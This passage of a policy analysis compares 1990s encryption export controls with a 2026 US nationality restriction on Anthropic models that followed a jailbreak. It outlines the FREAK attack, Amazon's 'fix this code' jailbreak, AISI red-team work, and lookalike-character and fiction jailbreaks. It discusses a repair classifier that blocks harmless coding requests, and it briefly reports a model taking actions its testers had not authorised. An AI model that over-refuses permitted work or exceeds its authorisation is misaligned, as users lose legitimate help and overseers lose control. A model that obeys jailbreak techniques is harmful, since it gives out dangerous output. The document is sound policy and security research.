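The length of the delay is much harder to estimate. Few people in the United States used encryption either, although it was legal there, so foreigners might have neglected it even without the controls. The committee thought the low use was probably due to some mixture of the controls and a general lack of interest in security. The United States is also a poor comparison, because the controls had weakened the products on sale there too.

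Encryption spread slowly after the government relaxed the rules in 2000, which suggests that lack of interest mattered a lot. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report scanning the million most popular web domains in March 2015 and finding that about 539,000 offered encrypted connections. Nearly half still didn't, fifteen years after the main legal obstacle had gone.

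The controls had the least effect on the most capable targets. Major powers used encryption they had developed themselves, some of it unbreakable in practice. Companies could also get around the rules legally. For example, an American company could sell a product without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which could add the encryption and sell the result. RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, announced a partnership with the Chinese government, whose scientists would develop new encryption software.

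None of this shows how much intelligence the controls preserved. That evidence would be secret, and no public study seems to have measured it.

### Foreign products

More foreign companies entered the encryption market as the controls continued. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard of the time. The researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

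Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research. The survey also counted products without measuring how many people used them, and a product can be less secure than advertised. When the National Research Council's committee looked at brochures and manuals for some foreign products in 1996, it found a British one that accepted a single letter or digit as a key, which left an attacker only 36 possibilities to try. But the committee had no reason to think comparable American products were better.

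Hoffman and colleagues also repeat a government advisory committee's example of Brokat, a German company that broke into internet banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get from Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped a foreign competitor win business that was mostly in other kinds of software.

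A U.S. Senate bill in 1999 would have let companies export strong encryption immediately wherever foreign products were equally strong. This is the same substitution argument, but it was stronger than in 1992 because there were more substitutes.

### Books, disks and the courts

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation, according to a footnote in the federal appeals court decision *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996 without bringing charges, and by then nobody could have recalled the copies.

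The government treated printed code differently from electronic code. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but that the same programs on a disk needed a licence. PGP's publisher took advantage of this in 1997 by printing the program's source code in books and shipping them to Europe, where volunteers did the tedious work of scanning the pages and assembling a working copy.

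Two academics challenged the controls as a restriction on free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department said he needed a licence to publish it. It first said the same about a paper describing the method, but withdrew that claim after Bernstein sued. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department, which took over most of the controls in 1996, told Junger he could export the first chapter of a textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled code.

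The controls depended partly on nationality, because they covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Junger taught encryption in a class on computer law and feared he would have to exclude foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that source code written for people to read can be protected speech, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse permission to publish. It also rejected the argument that export restrictions affect only foreigners, because Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake and anything put on the internet reaches Americans and foreigners at once.

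The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion in September 1999. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case ended in 2003, when the judge held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The blog post *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) argues that the government eased its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The dates fit that explanation, but also fit pressure from industry, Congress and foreign competitors. Legion LegalTech's case in 2026 ended similarly, before any ruling on the merits.

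Junger obtained a more durable ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, though national security can outweigh that protection. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the regulation would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption controls met this test.

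If a court ever treated access to a hosted model as speech, a nationality rule would have trouble passing this test. Officials would need evidence that shutting out foreigners reduces misuse, and there is very little. But extending speech protection from code to model access would be a large step. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish things they had written, while someone who asks a model for an exploit mostly wants to use a tool. A person who publishes a jailbreak prompt has a much better claim, since the prompt is ordinary written language, so controlling the prompt could raise a harder free-speech problem than controlling access to the model.

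The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000 and allowed most foreign customers to buy strong American encryption. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, later renamed BIS, describes three controls that remained. Companies had to submit products for review before selling them, report on exports afterwards, and get a licence for some sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern.

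### The weak encryption that stayed behind

When a browser opens a secure web page, it first agrees with the server on a method of encryption. In the 1990s the standards for this included weak "export" options so that American companies could comply with the rules. Much software still had these options after 2000.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack on them called FREAK. It works roughly like this:

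1. The attacker controls part of the network between the browser and the server, such as the WiFi in a café.
2. The browser asks for strong encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the export kind.
3. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key for RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its factors. (This is why RSA keys are so much longer than the keys in the table above.)
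4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the number, and can then read or change what passes between the two.

Factoring a server's weak key took hours, but an attacker could do it in advance. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that, to save computing time, a server usually created only one weak key and kept using it until the next restart.

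Logjam, a similar attack that followed two months later, targeted Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. It exploited a flaw in the standard itself, so even a browser that followed the standard correctly was vulnerable. Most of the affected servers used one of the same two 512-bit numbers. After about a week of calculations for each number, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about a minute.

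Computer scientists at the University of Michigan (2015) tracked the servers that exposed their users to FREAK, and Adrian and colleagues measured the same thing for Logjam:

| Servers offering encrypted web pages | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, spring 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
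| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not given |

These are shares of vulnerable servers and don't show how many people lost data. An attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim whose browser had the bug. Threatpost thought that probably only advanced attackers could exploit Logjam, and later reported that about 1% of servers still supported the export version of Diffie-Hellman.

Developers share the blame with the government, because after 2000 nobody had to keep the export options and developers could have removed them. The most common of the weak Logjam numbers first appeared in Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005. Still, the options existed only because of the export rules, and they endangered people who were using modern software. In the talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) argued that the rules had weakened the design of the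 standards badly enough to harm those users directly. Adrian and colleagues also point out that the 512-bit limit on keys was meant to let only the National Security Agency break the encryption, but two decades of better algorithms and computers made it possible for many others.

The measurements show that a large part of the web had a weakness for about fifteen years, and that many server operators removed it within a week of learning about it. They don't support Katie Moussouris's stronger conclusion, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that the 1990s controls "sparked a wildfire of global exploitation".

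### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. In 2013 it added controls connected with "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a device's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The main targets were companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments.

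The trouble came largely from a control on the technology for developing intrusion software. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a program made by a company in Munich. To get it fixed, the researcher explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and may include a short working example. The same information could help someone develop intrusion software, so sending it to Munich could require a licence. If the licence took 62 days, the average for BIS applications in 2025, criminals would have two more months to find the flaw themselves.

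Moussouris helped to renegotiate the controls as a member of the American expert group. In Luta Security's first article on the June order, Moussouris says the controls' wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence. Incident responders often have to share samples of an attacker's code with colleagues in several countries within hours. Moussouris has been a prominent critic of the controls, but the governments later accepted the main point.

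BIS proposed an American version in 2015 and shelved it after security researchers and companies objected. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule includes a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most exports of the controlled items without a licence. The exception has tighter limits for countries such as China and Russia, particularly for their governments. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into a system without permission.

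It took four years to correct the international wording and eight to produce a workable American rule. The final rule's requirements depend mostly on destination, type of user and purpose, and they allow for defensive work. Officials wrote Lutnick's June letter in about a day, and it required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their purpose.

It is unclear whether the control on intrusion software has kept tools away from many attackers. Moussouris thinks export controls on the new models would not impede attackers at all. That may well be true of people who write or download their own tools, but a licensing rule is easier to enforce against a company that sells spyware openly, because it has an address and staff. Anthropic resembles the spyware company in this respect more than a person using a jailbreak does.

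### How far the comparison with hosted models goes

The National Research Council's committee explained that encryption software was hard to control because anyone could copy it perfectly at almost no cost, so a single copy taken abroad could become any number of copies. The underlying algorithms were even harder to control because people could carry them across a border in their heads. A hosted model is different because its users never receive a copy. Misuse also involves the technique that gets past the safeguards and the answer the model gives, and these differ from the hosted model in how they can be controlled.

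| | Can a user keep and share it? | Can anyone make it useless later? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Yes | No |
| A hosted model | No | Yes, the provider can switch it off |
| A jailbreak technique | Yes | Usually, if the provider repairs the safeguards |
| A working exploit from the model | Yes | Only by patching the software it attacks |

Lutnick's order ended access to Fable 5 within hours, which no official could have done to PGP. The government can therefore control the model itself better than the encryption precedent suggests. But if someone steals or publishes the weights, the model becomes about as hard to recall as PGP was.

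The precedent fits the jailbreak technique better. The jailbreak in Amazon's report consisted of the words "fix this code", followed by some manual work. Moussouris joked about printing the words on a T-shirt with "this shirt is a munition" on the back, in the style of the 1990s protests against encryption controls. A licence requirement could not keep such a short phrase inside the United States. But unlike an encryption algorithm, a jailbreak stops working in every country once the model's safeguards are repaired.

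The encryption controls seem to have worked mainly on people who didn't try very hard to get strong encryption. A foreign business that bought an ordinary American browser got weak encryption by default, and most businesses never looked for anything better. Intelligence agencies could benefit from this indifference on a huge scale. This counts against a nationality rule for AI models, because someone who uses a jailbreak has already met a refusal and looked for a way past it. The rule would have to work on the sort of person the encryption controls seldom stopped. American companies also dominated the software market in the early 1990s more than American AI companies, which have capable open-weight rivals, dominate theirs now.

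A nationality rule, however, might not need to work for long. The encryption controls had to hold for years to be of much use to intelligence agencies, but a rule imposed in response to a jailbreak has to hold only until the fix is ready. In June, the fix took less than three weeks. Even someone determined to regain access may need a few days.

Moussouris compares what happened after the order to the 40-bit browser. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks more harmless programming requests from everybody, Americans included. Moussouris argues that every American developer is now under pressure to block too much to avoid a similar order. The mechanism does look similar, since in both cases a company that wants to keep its foreign customers gives all its customers a more limited product. But the damage should be easier to undo this time, because Anthropic can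 loosen its classifier for every user overnight. The export options were spread across millions of servers, and many of the owners probably didn't know they were there.

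## Costs to foreign researchers, defenders and allied safety work

A nationality rule also shuts out foreigners who look for jailbreaks so that the developer can fix them. If the rule slows their work, jailbreaks keep working longer for everyone who still has access, including Americans and anyone using an American's account.

Even a short delay could cancel the rule's benefit. In the earlier example with invented values, the rule prevented about 11 of 100 units of harm. Suppose the jailbreak in that example would last 20 days and do 5 units of harm a day. The rule starts after four days and cuts the daily harm to 4.3 units, saving 0.7 units a day for the remaining 16 days. If the repair takes three days longer because fewer people are working on it, the extra days add almost 13 units of harm, which is more than the rule prevented.

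### Who looks for jailbreaks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, is part of the British government, so it is a foreign person under the EAR. Its finding looks more serious than that of Amazon's researchers, who had obtained corrected code and scripts to test it. On 9 June, Fable 5's launch day, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses), wrote on X that it had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". According to the post, quoted by The Stack, Davies and a colleague, Giorgi Giglemiani, took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks in which the model takes several steps and uses tools, for example by running a program.

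The quoted post doesn't describe the answers, so it is hard to judge how much they would have helped an attacker. Three days later, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that none of the jailbreaks disclosed to it had led to a harmful result. Anthropic may have blocked AISI's technique by then, or decided that weaker models would give the same answers. But AISI had clearly found a weakness worth investigating, and under the June order Anthropic would have had to get a licence before AISI could start.

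It is harder to say how much other foreign testers contribute. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish the nationalities of people who report jailbreaks to it, and there seems to be no good count of foreign authors on AI safety papers. MacroPolo's figures on where AI researchers studied cover all AI research and don't show anyone's current nationality.

University groups and red-team firms often include people of several nationalities, so a rule could bar some members of a team from using the model. If an Indian doctoral student in Michigan designed an attack on Fable 5, an American student could run it but the Indian student could not, despite understanding it best. A red-team firm would have to keep its foreign staff off the project, as AI developers would with theirs.

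Losing some testers matters because nobody knows in advance who will find a given flaw. If ten teams examine a model and each independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular jailbreak within a month, there is a 65% chance that at least one finds it. If four of those teams are foreign and lose access, the chance falls to 47%. Real teams often try similar things, which makes each easier to replace, but a team with unusual methods would be a bigger loss than these figures suggest.

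An export control could also discourage foreign researchers from reporting the jailbreaks they find. A bug bounty hunter in Bangalore who found one through a borrowed American account would have to admit using that account to collect the reward. Some would report the jailbreak anyway, but others might keep quiet or sell it on the underground market, where buyers are unlikely to ask about the account.

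### Who lost access in June 2026

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, so at first Americans lost as much access as foreigners. Their access began to differ on 26 June, when Mythos 5 partially reopened.

| Who lost access | Model | When access returned | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American organisations on Lutnick's list | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | About 14 days |
| The general public, in all countries Anthropic serves | Fable 5 | 1 July | 18 days |
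| Project Glasswing partners abroad | Mythos 5 | After 1 July, exact date unclear | More than 18 days |
| The European Union, which had just received an offer of access | Mythos | Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September | About three months |

Every organisation in the first group was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Since the exemption included their foreign staff, a Canadian working for an exempt American bank could use Mythos 5 again, while a Canadian bank's security team had to wait. Most of the documented extra loss to foreigners comes from this difference between American and foreign organisations.

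The suspension probably affected few foreign researchers and defenders directly. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that around 50 organisations had access to Mythos 5, so no more than a few dozen of them can have been foreign. Those organisations presumably kept the April version, Mythos Preview, if Anthropic still offered it. The indirect effects could be wider, because defenders at a telecoms firm or a bank protect many more people than the company employs.

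Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have. The order interrupted an arrangement that was nearly ready, but it can't explain the whole delay, because the controls ended on 30 June and the talks went on for months.

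The gap seems to have been shorter for AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI published findings in August about Mythos 5 taking actions its testers hadn't authorised, so AISI evidently had access to that model at some point. Its joint test of Kimi K3 in July also suggests that British and American government testers were still working together after the order.

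The best-documented loss among ordinary customers is that of Legion LegalTech, whose developers in Canada lost access to the models, according to SC Magazine UK. The magazine also says that Fable 5 returned with nationality verification, but this is probably a confusion with the identity checks that Techzine says Anthropic was already preparing during the shutdown. Commerce had withdrawn the licence requirement, and Chatham House describes Fable 5 as available to users globally from 1 July.

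No university appears to have reported that foreign students had to abandon a project. Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that foreign defenders failed to find during the shutdown, or linked a later attack to the loss of the models. These harms are plausible but remain predictions. Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days, so few people can have built much work around it. A rule that cut off a model after a year would probably cause much more disruption.

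### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The letter had 54 signatories that day (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). By Monday it had more than 100, including security leaders from Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, Associated Press).

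The signatories argued that Amazon's technique only enabled secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive ability. They accepted that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but called them "not uniquely good". According to SC Media, they said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi had similar abilities. They thought it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason while China's public models were only months behind and its government probably had better private ones. They also asked for an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks in future.

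There is some tension in this argument, because if other models could do nearly the same work, defenders could use them too, and losing Fable 5 wouldn't hurt them much. The signatories said many of them regularly used other models for security audits.

The two claims are easier to reconcile if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. A hospital's security team may need approval from its lawyers before it sends code to a new provider, and its managers may forbid Chinese models altogether, while a criminal needs nobody's approval. Defenders may also need the best model for the hardest flaws, where the tests of exploit building showed a real gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This is reason to think that defenders lost something, but it doesn't show how much.

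The letter is also better evidence about a total shutdown than about a nationality rule. If a nationality rule had worked as written, most of the American signatories would have kept their access. The letter's case would then depend on the losses of foreign defenders, and the reported parts contain little about those.

Katie Moussouris, the only signatory who had read Amazon's report, argued in Luta Security's first article that the controls harmed defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers". She also asked the government there to restore defenders' access, including within Project Glasswing.

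The June shutdown also kept attackers away from Fable 5, so "nothing" is too strong. The claim is closer to the truth for a working nationality rule. A security engineer at a Dutch hospital would almost certainly obey the rule, since borrowing an American's identity could get the engineer fired. A skilled attacker wouldn't have that worry. If 90% of skilled foreign attackers evade the rule, as in the earlier invented example, it stops 10% of them and nearly all honest foreign defenders.

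Those defenders also protect people outside their own countries. If the Dutch engineer finds a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide and reports it to the maker, a hospital in Ohio gets the patch too. A rule that stops the engineer from finding the flaw leaves hospitals in both countries exposed, at least until someone else finds it.

Defenders may not always lose more from controls than attackers do. If a universal jailbreak gave anyone a tool for attacking power stations, keeping out one attacker could matter more than several weeks of lost defensive work. Moussouris has a good case against imposing controls over a jailbreak that rewords a request to fix code, but a weaker case against a brief shutdown over a much more dangerous one.

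### How allied governments responded

Sir Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for a British exemption over the weekend after the order. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that an anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Consistent with that claim, Britain got no separate exemption before the controls ended.

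*Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the order treated Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Italy in the same way, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Its claim that the order immediately fractured relations goes further than the public evidence, since the EU, Canada and Japan don't seem to have issued formal protests. At the G7 summit the following week, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between its members and other countries.

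The dispute over Britain's access to new models became more public in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for testing, though it reportedly gave access to comparable American organisations. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. Its spokesperson told IT Pro that "these risks do not stop at national borders", and the office said that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

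Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from Cairncross's office and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that officials wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

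A short head start for American defenders could be reasonable if the British testers at AISI could still test the models before release. But the companies launched these models on 22 September. AISI can test a public model like any other customer, but by then criminals can exploit the same jailbreaks. It also loses the chance to get the safeguards fixed before anyone depends on them.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If he is right, excluding AISI removes some of the best available testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute saw the decision as the start of a lasting change, and argued that Britain couldn't base its AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex instead argued that governments should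 make testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation has no power.

Washington soon relented, at least in part. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October report in the Telegraph that the administration had dropped its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. The change doesn't require developers to share their models, and it isn't publicly clear whether AISI has received every major model since.

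### The unpublished framework

The framework for reviewing frontier models that the administration finalised in August may itself limit sharing them with allies. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The events of September and October don't settle this. The official's reference to an existing policy could mean that the framework requires American testing first. But after the framework was complete, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so there can't have been an absolute ban that everyone followed. Officials may have had an informal policy and then changed their minds.

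The uncertainty itself can make companies cautious. A developer that shares a model with AISI gets some useful testing but risks a dispute with the government that shut down Fable 5. If the developer doesn't know the rule, withholding the model is safer for its business. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the left and right have asked the administration to publish the framework, which allied governments would find at least as useful.

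Foreign organisations may face a similar problem with trusted access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July CNBC report that partner lists at Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval. The White House replied that it doesn't approve AI releases and that participation is voluntary. A foreign bank that wants to join Project Glasswing may therefore need approval from American officials even without an export control.

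### Moves to other suppliers

The shutdown strengthened calls in Europe for AI that Washington can't switch off. Researchers at the University of Surrey responded with fairly modest advice for Britain. They recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, and that Britain invest in the AI capability a mid-sized country can afford. They also stressed spending on basic security, which would help defenders no matter which models attackers use.

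There is less evidence that the order made anyone change suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing Palantir, an American data company, with the French firm ChapsVision, and that a German agency had also changed vendors. Intelligence agencies seldom choose such systems in a week or two, and neither case involved Anthropic, so the order probably didn't cause either change. At most, it gave supporters of such changes a good example.

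Some customers had Chinese alternatives. By late June, Chinese models held several of the top places in usage on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But their often low prices may partly explain that usage, and a ranking on one service doesn't show who switched because of the order. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) described the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as filling the gap on 15 June, but it was much too early to know, since Z.ai didn't publish the model's weights until the next day.

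If foreign defenders move to Chinese models over several years, American developers will lose customers who report problems to them. That is a reasonable worry about a permanent rule, but eighteen days was too short to test it.

### Exemptions, licences and a short interruption

Exemptions from nationality rules seem likely to spare well-known institutions most of these problems. Lutnick could have exempted AISI in a single line, which would hardly have helped an attacker in Moscow. A short list could also have covered the EU's cybersecurity agency and the foreign Glasswing partners.

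The exemptions didn't work this way in June. Britain asked for one almost at once and didn't get it. The first exemptions came after two weeks, and all went to American organisations. The government was in a hurry and worried about who had access, and it was evidently unwilling to make exceptions even for close allies. It might do better with a list agreed in advance, which is roughly what the Surrey researchers want.

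A list of exemptions could include known organizations such as AISI, but it would still miss people officials can't identify in advance, such as a student in Warsaw or a bug bounty hunter in Bangalore who will find the next jailbreak. Exempting everyone from allied countries would cover the student, but it would also admit attackers from those countries and still exclude the bounty hunter in India.

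Licences don't solve the problem in practice. If Anthropic had applied for one on 12 June, BIS would have answered on 13 August at its average 2025 pace, six weeks after the controls ended. BIS might have moved faster for a foreign government, but it is much less likely to do so for a bounty hunter who can't yet say what there is to find and who would need Anthropic to apply on their behalf.

The June case gives more support to the reply that a short interruption is worth bearing. Most foreign customers lost a model they had used for three days, and could return to Opus 4.8 or a competitor. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, keeping attackers off Fable 5 for eighteen days would have easily justified that loss. But a nationality rule without a total shutdown wouldn't have kept them off.

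Lutnick's letter had no end date, so the people affected did not know the restriction would last eighteen days. A security team in Toronto had to decide in June whether to wait, pay for another model or redesign its work. Foreign Glasswing partners who waited still did not have Mythos 5 when the public regained access to Fable 5.

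## Fixing the jailbreak compared with restricting who has access

Foreign testers and defenders bear most of the burden of a nationality rule because it restricts access by citizenship. When a developer repairs its safeguards, the repair blocks the dangerous request for every user, including an American with a jailbreak, whose access an export control can't restrict. But the repair takes time to build, and it usually blocks some harmless requests as well.

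### The repair of June 2026

Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. It doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new wording from someone who knows roughly how the old trick worked. Anthropic also doesn't say how it counted cases. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a classifier that has blocked a request once will tend to block it again. A hundred blocked requests would also make an account conspicuous.

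*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post says that CAISI judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong overall, but not that it verified the figure, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports it the same way. The figure therefore seems to rest on Anthropic's word.

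The main drawback of fixing the jailbreak comes from the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, real harm starts at 70, and the classifier blocks everything above 40 (these numbers are invented). An attacker finds a phrasing that lowers the score by 20. A request that scored 80 now scores 60, which the classifier still blocks, but one that scored 55 now scores 35 and gets through. The jailbreak has worked, but only on a request that was never very dangerous. Anthropic can catch that request too by lowering the threshold to 30, but the classifier then also blocks honest requests that score 32.

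Anthropic had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Users complained that the model was too restrictive even before the new classifier was added, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It promised to reduce these false alarms but doesn't appear to have published their rate in July or since, so outsiders can't tell how much the classifier has improved.

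The repair also partly conflicts with Anthropic's own policy, which lists debugging and "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities in code" among the benign uses that its classifiers aren't meant to block. Some of the Amazon researchers' requests closely matched that description, since part of their code had publicly known flaws. A classifier that reliably blocks "fix this code" when the code has a security flaw will also block some programmers whose work the policy allows.

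Katie Moussouris had warned that fixing the jailbreak would only slow down defenders, and argues in Luta Security's second article that this is what happened. In Moussouris's view, each false alarm leaves a defender with the weaker Opus 4.8 while attackers keep using other models. Most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5. Moussouris also cites Anthropic's earlier research on classifiers, which found one prototype impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Moussouris wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to hinder defenders and drive up computing costs.

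The repair does hurt defenders, as critics argue, but it is hard to say how much. Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and was switched to Opus 4.8, which is annoying but not much of a loss. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable 5. The loss is bigger for difficult code, where Fable 5 might find something Opus 4.8 misses. Still, a false alarm deprives a defender of only one answer from Fable 5, while a nationality rule cuts foreign defenders off from the model entirely.

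### The measures in one sum

The formula for the nationality rule's benefit also works for a fix, but with a different end point for the jailbreak's life. Earlier, that life ended when the provider fixed the jailbreak. To compare the rule with a fix, the life has to end when the jailbreak would have stopped mattering without a fix, for example because the provider retired the model.

Suppose this takes 100 days and misusers would do one unit of harm a day. The government can act on day 20, and the repair is ready on day 70. As in the earlier example, misusers could do 60% of the harm with help from elsewhere (*s* = 0.6), so any measure could prevent at most 0.4 units a day.

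- The nationality rule covers 70% of the harm, and half of that comes from people who evade it. It prevents 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14 units a day.
- The repair covers everyone and stops 99% of them. It prevents 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 units a day.
- A shutdown covers everyone and nobody evades it, so it prevents the full 0.4 units a day.

| Measure | Days 20 to 70 | Days 70 to 100 | Harm prevented, out of 100 |
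|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality rule alone | 50 × 0.14 = 7 | 30 × 0.14 = 4.2 | About 11 |
| Repair alone | 0 | 30 × 0.396 = 11.9 | About 12 |
| Nationality rule until the repair, then the repair | 7 | 11.9 | About 19 |
| Shutdown until the repair, then the repair | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | 11.9 | About 32 |

The repair prevents slightly more harm in 30 days than the rule does in 80. The rule's only advantage here is speed, because an official can send a letter long before engineers have a classifier ready. The repair would still prevent more harm than the rule if it were ready by day 71. Keeping the rule in force alongside the repair for the last 30 days would prevent only another 0.04 units of harm.

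A shutdown can start as quickly as export controls and prevents much more misuse in the meantime, because it also blocks users in America. However, every honest customer loses the model for 50 days, which the table leaves out. A shutdown could easily be justified for a jailbreak that helped people attack power stations, but not for one that helps them find bugs any model can find.

A different value of *s* would change all four totals by the same proportion, so it wouldn't affect the ranking. But if people responsible for half the harm found a new wording that got past the repair, the repair alone would prevent only 6 units, and the rule alone would rank above it.

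Some people would probably find a new jailbreak after the fix. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It also mentions a well-known jailbreaker, "Pliny the Liberator", who claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards with lookalike characters and fictional stories. The proof doesn't show how much the next jailbreak will cost to find, and a fix that raises the cost from $300 to $14,000 would still prevent a lot of misuse.

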